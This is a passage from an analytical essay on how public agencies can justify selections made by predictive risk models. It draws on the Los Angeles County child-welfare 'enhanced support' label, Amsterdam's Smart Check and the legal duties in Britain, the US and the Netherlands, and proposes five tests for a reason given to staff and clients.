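English common law has no general duty to give reasons for official decisions. The House of Lords said so in *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), but it also held that fairness can require reasons in a particular case. Prisoners serving life sentences were entitled to know why the Home Secretary had set the minimum time they would serve, because without reasons they couldn't tell whether the decision was open to challenge. Some statutes also require reasons. A benefit claimant, for example, can usually ask for a written statement of reasons for a decision she can appeal.

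British courts are also suspicious of reasons given after a decision. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), the Court of Appeal refused to let a council defend a homelessness decision with reasons quite different from those it had originally given. An official who never saw the score has an advantage, since her notes can contain only reasons she had at the time. But if she were asked to defend the selection, she would have to invent a reason or get one from someone else afterwards.

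The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22. Organisations now have more freedom to automate significant decisions, except where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and requires organisations to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

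A DWP employee who reviews a claim without seeing its rating seems to have meaningful involvement in the decision to pay or refuse, because she relies on the claimant's evidence and can change the outcome. She has no involvement in the referral. To get the Act's safeguards for the referral, a claimant would have to show that being picked for review is a significant decision. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account, but they don't have to follow it.

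Central government also has an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which departments publish descriptions of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. DWP has published one for its advances model. The standard is government policy, with exemptions for sensitive information, and nobody can use it to obtain reasons for a particular decision.

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that British discrimination law bears on whether staff should see a prediction. They compare withholding a model's uncertain predictions from staff with showing them alongside a warning, and consider the warning easier to defend under the Equality Act 2010. Models tend to be less certain about groups with sparse or unreliable data, so withholding would more often leave officials to decide those groups' cases without a prediction. Their legal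 analysis covers two hypothetical cases, and they don't claim that warnings are known to improve decisions. An agency that hides every score, as DWP does with advances, avoids this particular difference in treatment.

### Selection for review

A claimant whose review finds nothing wrong usually has no decision to appeal, so most of these duties do not apply to her. The people a model flags by mistake are therefore the least likely to receive reasons, whereas someone who loses a benefit can at least demand the reasons for the loss.

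American law is the clearest on whether an agency must give reasons for choosing whom to investigate. In *SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien, Inc.* (1984), the Supreme Court said that an administrative investigation does not trigger due process because it "adjudicates no legal rights". That case was about a financial regulator's subpoenas, and a visit to someone's home raises separate questions about searches. But a client who objects only to the agency choosing her file has little basis for a due process claim. In Britain, *Doody* leaves room to argue that fairness requires reasons for a selection, but the argument is weak when the person can still respond before the agency makes a decision.

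In 2020, the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system, for violating the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI combined records from several agencies to produce "risk reports" on people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A report had no legal effect by itself and only marked someone as worth investigating, but the court held that it still had a significant effect on the person's private life. The court objected that the system was not transparent enough for anyone to check, and that the law did not require the authorities to tell people about reports on them. It did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR. The judgment is good support for requiring agencies to justify whom they select for investigation, but it comes from a single trial court and concerned an unusually secretive system.

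Other laws limit whom an agency may select, even when they give the client no right to reasons. The Dutch regulator acted against the childcare benefits model because its use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In Britain, public bodies must consider in advance how their policies affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). The software compared passers-by with a watchlist, and an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The court held that the police had breached the duty because they had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The officer's check did not excuse them, since checking individual matches could not show whether the software made more mistakes with some groups.

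## Los Angeles County: a label and a case history in place of a number

An agency that keeps risk scores from its staff can give them other information instead. The Los Angeles County Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) has done this since August 2021, when it began testing a risk model in three regional offices. The model scores open investigations overnight. In place of the scores, staff see an "enhanced support" label on the highest-scoring investigations and a short summary of the family's history on all of them.

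In *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2022) describe how they designed the system with the county. DCFS had hired thousands of new caseworkers in a few years, and many supervisors were also inexperienced. A new caseworker could be assigned a very complicated case, and a senior manager might not look at it until the investigation was nearly over.

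### Closer supervision for one investigation in ten

The model runs after hotline staff have opened an investigation, so it plays no part in deciding whether to investigate a family. It influences how closely supervisors follow the case. California's social services department had advised against tying a risk model to any specific decision, so the designers placed this one between decisions. That makes "why me?" easier to answer than in the invented county. A caseworker can truthfully tell a mother that somebody reported a concern and that hotline staff thought it needed a visit. The caseworker needs to mention the model only if the mother asks why a senior manager has taken an interest.

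An investigation gets the label if its score is in the top 10% and it includes at least one child aged ten or under. The designers chose 10% because supervisors could give that many cases extra attention. They added the age limit because about 90% of deaths from maltreatment involve children that young. DCFS gives staff a list of optional responses to a label, such as reviewing all the family's records before the first visit, consulting a senior manager at the start, or bringing in community services early.

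Putnam-Hornstein and her co-authors wanted to label a small number of cases to draw supervisors' attention to them. This fits what Eiermann and colleagues found in Colorado, where workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. The designers also wanted a label that would not stigmatise a family or be confused with the risk levels in California's other assessment tools. Their original label was "complex risk". *Risk Stratification Pilot Implementation Monitoring* (Kalisher and Abendroth, 2022) reports that an advisory group on racial disparities asked for something less negative.

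"Enhanced support" describes what the agency should do rather than what is wrong with the family. It is kinder but vaguer. Someone who found it in a file could not tell that it was a prediction, let alone a prediction of foster care, and might think the family had asked for help.

Like Allegheny's "high-risk protocol", the label hides little from staff who know the rule, because only a score of 10 on the scale of 1 to 10 can trigger it. They still can't tell whether the family barely reached the top tenth or is far above the threshold. Without a label, the score could be anything from 1 to 9, or 10 if all the children are over ten years old.

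### How often the label is right

The designers trained the model on reports from 2016 and 2017, using 292 facts from DCFS's records. The largest group, 109 of them, concerns earlier allegations. Others describe the current report, the ages of the people involved, and past cases and placements. The model doesn't use race or location, because community partners asked the designers to leave them out.

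The model predicts whether a child will enter foster care within 24 months of the report. Community members and others the designers consulted preferred this outcome because it involves a court hearing and lawyers, whereas a finding of neglect is largely up to the caseworker. But the model still partly predicts what DCFS will do, because about a third of the children who entered foster care did so as a result of the investigation that the model was scoring.

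When the designers tested the model on cases it had not learned from, 56.9% of the children it would have labelled entered foster care. The label would have covered 40.8% of all the children who entered care. For every 1,000 children, the figures are roughly as follows.

| | Entered foster care | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 56 | 43 | 99 |
| Not labelled | 82 | 819 | 901 |
| Total | 138 | 862 | 1,000 |

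The label is therefore right more often than not, unlike New York's flags or the invented county's. This is partly because the outcome is much more common here, at nearly 14% of investigated children. But most of the children who enter foster care have no label, so a caseworker shouldn't assume that a child without one is at low risk. The designers put the risk for unlabelled children at 8% in one place and 9% in another, and the table's figures support 9%.

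They also report a ranking score of 0.830. As with the ranking figures for Allegheny's housing tool, this means the model would score a child who entered foster care above one who didn't about 83% of the time. An addendum by Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2026), in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, wrongly describes this as the share of cases the model classified correctly. If the label is treated as a prediction of foster care, that share is about 87.5% (875 of the 1,000 children in the table), barely better than the 86.2% for a model that labelled nobody. A supervisor who relied on the addendum might tell a family that the label is right 83% of the time, when the true figure is 57%.

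The designers also checked whether the model identified children in physical danger. They looked at 19 children who had died by homicide after an investigation that included a child aged ten or under. The model would have labelled an investigation of ten of them (53%) before they died, compared with about 10% of children who did not die. The difference is large, though it is based on only 19 deaths.

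The county had earlier tried a separate model, Project AURA, which it finished testing in 2014. According to 17sog (2026), in *The Number that Knocks*, a newsletter critical of such tools, AURA identified 171 cases at the highest risk but also raised 3,829 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alerts were right. The two models may not have predicted the same outcome, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but AURA's false alarms are a possible reason for DCFS to limit the number of labels.

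### Why staff see a history instead of weights

DCFS could have shown staff which facts contributed most to each score. The model is a weighted formula, which the designers chose partly because it was easier to interpret than the alternatives. A more complicated model from an earlier statewide project ranked cases only slightly better, at 0.84. But the designers judged that the individual weights would be "of little use" to frontline staff.

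They were right to be wary, because weights can mislead when the factors they apply to tend to occur together. Suppose a model counts a family's earlier reports and allegations, and the two counts are the same in nearly every family. One formula gives 0.4 points for each report and nothing for allegations, a second gives 0.2 points for each report and each allegation, and a third gives nothing for reports and 0.4 points for each allegation. A family with five of each gets 2 points from all three formulas, which predict about equally well. But someone reading the weights would conclude from the first formula that allegations don't matter, and from the third that reports don't.

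Los Angeles used a fitting method called LASSO, which sets many weights to exactly zero. When facts are as closely related as these, fitting the model to a slightly different set of past cases could change which one keeps its weight. A caseworker who told a mother that "your earlier reports counted for a lot, but the allegations didn't" would be describing a difference that arose from which past cases happened to be used.

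Some explanations of a score are still possible. If one of the reports was about another family, DCFS could remove it and run the model again. Both counts would fall, and DCFS could tell the mother how much her score had changed. The CJEU suggested this kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The designers don't describe a feature that would let staff do this.

The designers instead built an investigation overview report, which summarises DCFS's records on a family. They asked supervisors in the three pilot offices what information they needed and watched them search the old case management system for it. From this they developed 16 indicators, and the overview lists any that apply. DCFS made the overview available for every open investigation in those offices, whether or not it had a label, and updated it nightly. Some staff wanted dozens of items, but the designers kept it short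 so that it would prompt a closer look at the records rather than replace one.

*The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (DCFS, 2022) gives figures for some of the facts that staff said they looked for when they had time. All of these facts were more common in labelled investigations.

| Recorded fact | Labelled investigations | Other investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless address | 22% | 7% |
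| Earlier termination of parental rights | 14% | 3% |
| Child with a disability | 15% | 3% |
| Record of being unable to locate the family | 26% | 8% |
| Adult with a childhood history of maltreatment | 56% | 22% |

One of the labelled investigations concerned a five-year-old girl. Someone at a social service agency had reported that her caretaker couldn't look after her. The records showed two earlier confirmed allegations of neglect, a previous case in which the family received services at home, and an adult with a confirmed history of physical abuse. A supervisor who saw only the label could tell the caseworker to be careful. With the history, she could also ask whether that adult was living with the girl and whether the earlier services had helped. The caseworker can check both points, and the family can dispute them.

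These facts are good reasons to look closely at the case, but they don't explain why the model labelled it. Staff chose the 16 indicators because they were useful in an investigation, and they may not include the facts that raised a particular score. A caseworker who has read the overview could honestly say, "A computer model picked your case for closer supervision, and I don't know which facts counted most. I'm worried about the two earlier findings of neglect."

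### What the records leave out and get wrong

The overview uses only the fixed fields that staff fill in, so it leaves out their written notes. It also leaves out a family's history in other counties. According to Kalisher and Abendroth, staff who used the overview asked for more information, including mental health records, police records and family strengths. A summary mostly about past trouble can make a parent look worse than the full file would.

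The entries may also be unfair when they are written. Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *DCF(S) Stands for Dividing and Conquering Families* (2023) draws on conversations with mothers who had lost children to the system and interviews with people who worked in it. The campaign group argues that caseworkers' personal ideas of good parenting shape what they record, so a dirty house or a family's inability to afford a crib counts against the mother. It sees this as part of the surveillance of poor and Black families.

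The objection applies to the overview as well as the model, because both rely on the same records. According to Los Angeles County DCFS, 75% of labelled investigations involved a history of inconclusive allegations, compared with 44% of the others. A caseworker who sees several such allegations listed together may find them more convincing than any one of them alone.

Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues checked whether the label was equally reliable across racial groups. Of the children who would have received it, 58% of Black children, 56% of Hispanic children and 53% of white children entered foster care. They point out that these rates don't show whether the records or past decisions were biased. If DCFS had removed some Black children without good reason, a model that predicted more such removals would look accurate. The overview at least gives a parent a specific entry to dispute. It also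 has a link staff can use to report wrong data or question a label.

### Who can see the label

Under the original design, everyone working on an investigation may see its label, including the caseworker, the supervisor and the assistant regional administrator (a senior manager). The designers reasoned that these people couldn't plan extra help together if some of them didn't know the label. In New York, by contrast, caseworkers don't learn that the model flagged a case.

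Caseworkers may have to rely on a supervisor to tell them about a label. DCFS now displays its labels in software called a supervision tool. In October 2025, the project team interviewed staff at three offices and learned that caseworkers had no access to the tool. Supervisors could open it but didn't use its second screen, because they generally had to confirm detailed information in the case management system anyway.

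This doesn't prove that DCFS has changed its rule. The interviews were about a newer use of the model, and those three offices didn't start using the enhanced support label until 2026. A caseworker may also be entitled to know about a label but have no screen that shows it. Some caseworkers in the original pilot clearly knew about the labels, because they discussed labelled cases in a focus group.

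This gap still matters when a mother tells her caseworker that an old report was about someone else. The caseworker can pass that on, but she can't see whether the case has a label, and she may not realise that the mistake could have affected the labelling as well as the family's history. Early in the pilot, staff suggested adding the label to the case management system, which would have put it where caseworkers already work.

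### What staff thought of it

Kalisher and Abendroth surveyed supervisors in September and October 2021 and held focus groups with supervisors and caseworkers. The groups were small, and on one question two people accounted for 14% of the answers. Allon Kalisher also led the project's monitoring, so this was not an outside evaluation.

Some supervisors said the label clearly helped, and others said it made no difference to how they supervised. Most found the new reports useful because they no longer had to search several systems for a family's history, though some thought a normal investigation would have turned up the same facts. Two of the three offices changed how they worked. One introduced a protocol with earlier and more frequent consultations, and the other increased oversight by managers. People who were supervising labelled cases were more positive than those who weren't.

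The main complaint was about time. One caseworker asked, "Is 30 days realistic when there's that much history?" Some said that their other families had to wait while they worked on a labelled case. Such delays matter because about six in ten of the children who enter foster care come from cases without a label. Another staff member complained of having to answer questions about a single labelled case twice a week. Caseworkers suggested a special unit of experienced staff for the labelled cases.

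Some staff had feared that labels would lead to more removals. In the first 11 months, 21.0% of children in labelled investigations in the pilot offices entered foster care, compared with 23.3% of children in similar investigations elsewhere. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076), but there was no sign of the increase they feared. One supervisor still thought the tools were biased because of the records they used.

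The published results show that supervisors found the history useful. They don't cover what staff told families about the label, or whether the history helped anyone answer a parent's questions.

### A second look at low-risk reports

In July 2025 DCFS began using the model to find investigations it might not need to carry out, a process it calls Enhanced Referral Review. Hotline staff often have only minutes and a partial account from the caller when they decide whether to open an investigation. DCFS policy already allowed an assistant regional administrator to cancel an investigation afterwards, and the model now identifies candidates for cancellation.

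To qualify, a case must be in the bottom half of the risk ranking and not need an immediate visit. DCFS also excludes cases with certain serious allegations, such as sexual or physical abuse, or certain kinds of child protection history. From mid-July to mid-December 2025, the three offices in the trial opened 2,005 investigations. The model ranked 1,167 of them in the bottom half, but only 378, or 19% of all the investigations, met all the criteria.

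Staff then read the hotline's account of the call to decide whether to hold a meeting about a flagged case. At the meeting, they can continue the investigation, cancel it, or cancel it and connect the family with services. All three offices decide by consensus.

Two of the offices, Palmdale and Santa Clarita, meet weekly and fill in a consultation worksheet. It covers the reason for the report, the team's worries, complicating factors, the family's strengths, grey areas and next steps, and includes a ranking from 1 to 10. Staff record who attended and what they decided, and add the worksheet to the family's file. The assigned caseworker can read the notes if the investigation continues, and if someone reports the family again, the next team can see why the last one cancelled the earlier investigation. The third office, Torrance, holds shorter, less structured meetings as cases come in, but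 records its reasons for cancelling an investigation.

Unlike a label or a list of old records, the worksheet prompts staff to write down their own reasons. It has a place for facts that favour the family, which staff who used the overview had found missing from it. A later reader can challenge a reason such as "the grandmother has moved in and is caring for the children" by checking whether she is still there.

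Staff quickly found that the model sometimes labeled a neglect case low risk when the hotline's notes described something that clearly needed investigating. All three offices reported this problem. The families in these cases typically had little history in the system, so the model had little data that could raise their scores. An experienced worker could tell from the notes that a case needed investigating, but someone who saw only "low risk" might miss it.

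DCFS had also found in an earlier review that families with low scores can still need help. It looked at 40 low-scoring reports about Black children, none of which had led to a confirmed allegation, and found that many of the investigations had still been appropriate because the families needed services or follow-up. Many involved domestic violence.

Staff in Palmdale and Torrance said that shared accountability made decisions feel safer. This is understandable, since a caseworker who cancels an investigation alone will be blamed if the child is later hurt. But shared decisions can also make it hard to establish who was responsible for a mistake, which Thompson called the problem of many hands. DCFS limits this problem by requiring an assistant regional administrator to approve each cancellation. Where staff complete a worksheet, it also shows who took part, though it may not show who had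 doubts about a consensus decision.

The records are less complete when staff don't cancel an investigation. Staff said it would be useful to record why they didn't choose a flagged case for review, or why they chose it but continued the investigation. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues report how many cases the model flagged but not how many the offices cancelled. DCFS planned three months of closer monitoring from May 2026 to collect this information and find out whether anyone reported the families again.

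### A fall in deaths and near-deaths

The county's results for the enhanced support label are encouraging. The model scored investigations throughout the county, but during the pilot DCFS showed the labels only to staff in three offices. The researchers could therefore compare labelled cases in those offices with cases elsewhere that would have received the label.

In the first 11 months, the rate of new reports after labelled investigations was 17.7% in the pilot offices, compared with 22.2% for similar cases elsewhere (p = 0.004). For unlabelled cases, the rates were almost the same, at 10.4% and 10.1%. This makes it less likely that the difference arose because people in the pilot offices' areas were less inclined to report families.

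Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety*, a press release from September 2024, reported significant improvements in an analysis that ran to December 2023, and no increase in racial disparities. The 2026 addendum reports that the rate of deaths and near-deaths in the months after a labelled investigation was 23% lower in the pilot offices than after similar investigations elsewhere. It calls the difference statistically significant but gives neither the number of children nor a margin of error, so 23% could mean 10 cases instead of 13, or 100 instead of 130.

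DCFS considered location, participation in other pilot projects, and other factors when it chose the three pilot offices, so the choice was not random. Those offices may have had better managers or better local services for the most troubled families, and these advantages would not necessarily show up in the other cases. The people who built the model also helped produce the addendum, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

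Even if the system prevented deaths, the comparison can't show that hiding the number helped. Staff in the pilot offices received the label, the overview, training and a list of suggested practices. Staff in the other offices received none of these and saw no score either. In the pilot offices' labelled cases, a preliminary analysis found more staff contacts and more conversations with people who knew the family. That extra work could have protected children just as well if the screen had shown "10" instead of "enhanced support". In the Colorado trial, where teams saw numbers, injury admissions fell by a similar proportion, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

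Staff in the pilot offices could open the overview for every family, but new reports fell only among families with a label. This is weak evidence that the overview alone did little to prevent new reports, and that the label or the extra attention mattered more. But staff may have used the overview less for the other families, whose rate of new reports also had less room to fall.

DCFS expanded the system to three more offices in June 2025 and to most of the rest in early 2026. The last office was due to start in late summer. Because the offices joined at different times, researchers could compare those that had just started with those still waiting. That would be a better test than studying the original three offices alone. To find out whether hiding the number matters, DCFS would also have to show the score to staff in some randomly chosen offices and keep everything else the same.

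## Other ways to support justification, and the tests they must pass

Los Angeles gives its staff a family history, which helps them decide what to ask about but doesn't explain why the model picked the case. Other designs come closer to explaining the selection. An agency can list the facts that raised a score, show what happened to similar families, or work out what would have changed the result. It can also show staff the score after they have made their own decision, write them a script, or name an official who is accountable for the selection. Comparing these designs is easier with a standard for the reasons they give staff.

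### Five tests for a reason

A reason for selecting a case should be true of that case, have influenced the selection, and be a permissible ground for choosing people. The worker should be able to check it and the client to dispute it. A reason can pass any four of these tests and fail the other one, as these examples from the invented county show.

| Test | A reason that fails only this test |
|---|---|
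| True of this case | "Someone named you in a hotline call", when the call was about another woman |
| Influenced the selection | "You're behind on the rent", when the model has no data on rent |
| Permissible ground | "You aren't a citizen", when the law forbids the county to count that |
| Worker can check it | "You had psychiatric treatment", when only the hospital can open the record |
| Client can dispute it | "Someone reported shouting", when the worker may ring the caller but may not tell the client about the call |

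Agencies may be most tempted to drop the influence test because a true and relevant fact seems like a good enough answer, even when it leads the client to dispute the wrong record.

"Influenced" needs a careful definition. Suppose the county's formula starts every family at 22 points and adds five for the mother's hotline call, three for her month in a shelter and one for food assistance, for a total of 31. A visit requires at least rank 19, which starts at 30 points. Without the call she would have had 26 points, and without the shelter stay 28, both too low for a visit. Without the food assistance she would have had 30 and still been on the list. All three records raised her score, but only the call and the shelter stay affected whether the county chose her.

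The worker and the client need separate tests because each person can catch different mistakes. The worker can open the old file and see that an investigator closed the case without action, while the mother knows that nobody ever investigated her.

An agency could object that it can't always meet the last test because it sometimes has to protect the person who made a report. That is a good reason to withhold a fact, but not to replace it with a more convenient one. The agency can tell the client that it is withholding something and have someone independent check what it withholds.

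A reason can also pass all five tests and still be too weak for the action it is meant to support. A month in a shelter may justify offering a family help but not forcing an investigation on them.

### Lists of what counted

In the simplest design, software attaches reason codes to a score, which are short standard phrases such as "previous hotline call". A feature attribution goes further and gives each fact a share of the score. In the county's formula, each fact's share is its number of points. More complicated models need a method such as SHAP, which adds the facts to the model in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score.

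Those averages are easy to misread. Suppose a different model adds eight points only when a family has both a hotline call and a shelter stay. Whichever fact SHAP adds second is credited with all eight points, so each averages four over the two possible orders. A worker who sees "shelter stay: 4" will assume that the score would fall by four without the stay, but it would fall by eight.

Staff who use risk scores seem to want lists of this kind. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, asked 12 call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County about ten possible additions to the hotline tool. Eight discussed a display of the factors the tool had and had not considered, and six thought it would help. One supervisor expected it to help them justify disagreeing with a score, even if it showed factors they thought the tool shouldn't use.

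However, a bare list was not enough for them. One sample screen showed that this was the mother's fourth referral. A screener immediately asked what was in the reports, because all four could be about the same incident or come from neighbours who kept reporting each other. To pass the test of being checkable, each item on a list needs a link to the record behind it.

Attributions can also make decisions worse. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment at a public employment service, where counsellors used a model to predict which jobseekers would be out of work for a long time. One group also saw SHAP attributions. The researchers found that explanations could harm decisions by drawing attention to a factor that conflicted with what the counsellor already believed. The counsellor then focused too much on that factor and too little on other relevant ones.

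Some people would rather not see the reasons for a score. In the experiments reported in *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. The participants were not frontline staff, but a benefits office that rewards its staff for finding overpayments could create the same incentive. Such an office should show staff the reasons automatically, without requiring a click.

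### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to build reasons into Smart Check, a system for checking welfare applications that the city piloted for a few months in 2023. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the tool used 15 pieces of data to label applications as worth investigating, and showed which data had led to the label. One enforcement employee checked whether a labelled application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and someone in another department made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the label too much.

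The entry doesn't make clear whether staff saw the score behind the label. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who obtained the model, found that an application needed a score above 0.56 to get the label. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from the facts it uses, so people can see how it reached a score.

Many of these reasons would have been easy to check. The model used an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). An employee could compare the addresses with the official register, and the applicant could explain why she had moved. None of the published accounts covers what staff told applicants.

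Smart Check still failed in a pilot of nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people for investigation than the city had wanted and, according to the Pulitzer Center article, was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. It was also more likely to flag women and Dutch nationals by mistake. The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, describes the model more favorably, as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false alarms. But by that account too, the city couldn't rule out discrimination. It stopped the project in November 2023.

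Staff reading the reasons one file at a time could hardly have noticed this bias, because a line about assets or addresses looks neutral. An earlier version of the model didn't use nationality, yet it wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The test of permissible grounds therefore requires both reading the list of facts the model uses and comparing its mistakes across groups of people.

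Clients can help with the first of these checks. After a council of welfare recipients and advocates objected to Smart Check's use of age, the city removed age as a factor, but the council still wanted the whole project stopped. Henk Kroon, who helps people claim benefits in Amsterdam, feared that such a system would let officials "hide themselves behind digital walls".

### Similar families

An agency could instead show staff what happened in similar cases. Kawakami and her co-authors sketched a screen showing the three past cases most similar to the current one and their outcomes. Six of the nine people they asked thought it would be at least somewhat useful. A supervisor who disagreed said that a neighbour's case has nothing to do with what is going on in your house.

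The supervisor's objection is good if the worker offers the three cases as reasons, because they are facts about other families. Unless the model works by looking up the nearest cases, those three also had no special influence on the selection. The mother can't dispute them, because she has no right to read another family's file.

Three cases are also too few to show how large the risk is. About 16% of families ranked 19 in the invented county are heading for a foster care placement. If a worker sees three typical past families from that rank, there is a 59% chance (0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84) that none of them had a child placed in care. Two workers with equally risky families could therefore form opposite impressions. It would be better to tell both of them that eight of 50 families at this rank are heading for placement.

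### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result (for example, "without the hotline call, the county would not have chosen you"). Such an explanation is the most direct way to pass the influence test.

Allegheny's staff liked a version that let them change the information themselves, and all eight people who discussed it expected it to help. They wanted to leave out dead relatives, or a father's time in jail ten years ago if he had since turned his life around. They also suggested safeguards, such as showing the supervisor both the original and adjusted scores and having the worker explain the change in writing. Kawakami and colleagues only showed people sketches of most of these ideas, so they couldn't test whether any would improve decisions.

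Changing one fact at a time can hide a real influence. Suppose a formula adds eight points if a family has a hotline call, a shelter stay or both. A family with both would keep its eight points if the county removed either one, so neither would seem to matter. The software therefore has to try removing facts in combination.

A counterfactual can also be true but useless. A mother can't act on being told that she would have scored lower if she were ten years older. A counterfactual about the shelter stay could even do harm by discouraging her from going there again. The explanation should address whether the record is right and whether the county should count it, not how she should have behaved.

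### A view recorded before the score

The Colorado teams that Eiermann and colleagues studied looked at the score only after reaching their own view. Clients still get no reason for their selection, but this order protects the worker's reasons for the case decision from the score's influence, as long as the software locks her first entry and shows when she wrote it.

The agency could then show the worker the reasons for the score with the score itself. One Allegheny screener wanted the tool to highlight only the unusual factors that had pushed the score up, since screeners already know the usual ones by that stage. Seven people discussed a prompt about factors they might have missed, which would appear when their view differed sharply from the score, and six thought it would be at least somewhat helpful. The agency should also show the prompt when the worker agrees with the score, because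 the worker's view and the score may both be based on the same mistaken record.

This can't fully work for the outreach worker in the invented county, whose list contains only flagged families.

### A script that mentions the model

A script can help staff who know nothing about the individual score. Another Dutch municipality uses a model to choose which benefit recipients to call in for an interview. According to its entry in the Algorithm Register, the municipality uses the model only for the invitation, and an employee decides whether the person is entitled to the benefit. A caseworker could say almost exactly that at the start of the interview.

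The script has to match how the agency chooses people. Johnson County, Kansas, is running a trial of mental health outreach that it hopes will keep people out of jail. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) says the county picks 100 people from high, medium and low risk groups, and doesn't tell the crisis team which group anyone is in, so that everybody gets the same attention. A script that began "you're at high risk" would be false for many of the people the team contacts. The team could truthfully say that the county used a model to sort people by risk and is contacting some from each group.

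A general statement like this can be true, describe a real influence and rest on a permissible ground, and a worker can check it against the agency's published rules. But it contains nothing about the particular client, so she can't use it to find a mistake in her own records and needs someone she can ask.

### A named official, and someone to help

An agency can give the worker the name and direct phone number of an official who is accountable for selections and can correct the records. If a quarter of the 100 families ask, and each answer takes two hours, the official will need 50 hours. This design can pass all five tests, because the official can find whichever reason applies and discuss it with the worker and the client.

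A name and a number won't be enough for many clients. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) interviewed people seeking land deeds near Chennai, India, and affordable housing around Boston, US. They also spoke to officials and to the lawyers, case managers and charity workers who helped the applicants. The decisions they studied were made without algorithms, so the research is about how people dispute official decisions in general.

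One Boston applicant won her appeal after the housing authority refused her priority for housing, but said afterwards that she still didn't understand the refusal. Her case manager had understood it and guided her through the appeal. The applicant also said she wouldn't appeal another time, because she was an immigrant and didn't want to bother anybody. An agency that counts appeals to find out how many of its reasons are wrong would miss people who, like her, are reluctant to appeal.

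Clients may also have a good defence against the reason given for a decision without realising it. A Boston lawyer explained that disabled tenants can ask for a "reasonable accommodation". The housing authority isn't supposed to insist on that phrase, but it may not look further if the tenant doesn't use it. Karusala and her co-authors suggest that an explanation should come with a list of common defences. They are sceptical of counterfactual explanations, which tend to imply that the decision was right and that the client has to change.

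Near Chennai, charity workers asked officials to sign and date copies of applications so that nobody could later deny receiving them. The named official should likewise sign and date a copy of a client's complaint. In the Boston area, a housing authority sent letters giving applicants a chance to explain a criminal record before it refused them. Few replied, and one manager wondered whether the letters had arrived. An outreach worker who is already at the client's door can improve on a letter by offering that chance in person.

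Karusala told Harvard's engineering school that intermediaries should know how decisions work because "they're the ones that bridge communities and public services". In the invented county, that is a reason to explain the selection to the housing charity as well as to the outreach worker.

### One visit, four kinds of information

A mother opens the door and asks the worker why the county chose her. The worker doesn't yet know that a hotline call in the mother's file was about another woman.

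If the worker has only the flag, she can say, "A county computer model put your family on a list for home visits. I can't see why. Being on the list doesn't mean you've done anything wrong." The mother learns that a model was involved but not what information it relied on, so she can't correct any mistakes in it.

Suppose the worker's screen shows a score of 19, along with how often families with that score have a child placed in care. She can say, "The model puts families into 20 groups, and yours is in the second highest. About five in six families in that group don't have a child placed in foster care. I don't know which records put you there." The mother now has a better idea of the risk, which may frighten or reassure her, but she still can't find the mistake.

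With an attribution list, the worker sees "hotline call 5, shelter stay 3, food assistance 1". She can say, "The model counted a call to the child protection hotline, a stay in a shelter and some food assistance. The call counted most." The mother can reply that nobody has ever called the hotline about her. But the worker doesn't know what happened after the call, whether the county would have visited without it, or who can remove the call from the record.

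A one-page justification sheet could answer those questions without showing the worker any score.

| Part of the sheet | What it contains |
|---|---|
| How the county chose this family | A model predicts foster care placements within two years. The county can afford to visit the highest-ranked tenth of families. |
| How often the list is right | About 25 of every 100 families on it are heading for a placement. |
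| Records that made the difference | A hotline call, which an investigator closed without action, and a month in a shelter. If either record is wrong, this family should not be on the list. |
| Other records that counted | Food assistance, which made no difference to the selection. |
| Common mistakes | The record is about someone else, describes a problem that is over, or repeats an earlier report. |
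| Who can correct it | The name and direct number of an official who will reply within five working days. |
| Reasons for any offer of help | Blank until the worker has finished the visit. |

Once the worker is sure nobody else can overhear, she can say, "The county uses a model to decide which families to offer visits. It chose yours because of a hotline call, which an investigator closed without action, and a month in a shelter. It wouldn't have chosen you without both of those. Most families on the list aren't heading for the problem we're worried about. Are those records right?"

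The mother says the call wasn't about her. The worker compares the date of birth in the old report with the mother's and rings the official, who removes the call and reruns the model. The family drops off the list, though the worker can still offer a cot. The official then has to move the call to the other woman's file, which may put her on the list.

### Respectable reasons for something else

A justification sheet could also give an agency a better way to mislead people. Suppose the county's formula adds six points for living in a certain neighbourhood, and the county would rather not admit it. A family there starts with 22 points and gets six for its address and three for a shelter stay, for a total of 31. The software leaves "sensitive" factors off the sheet, so the worker sees only the shelter stay.

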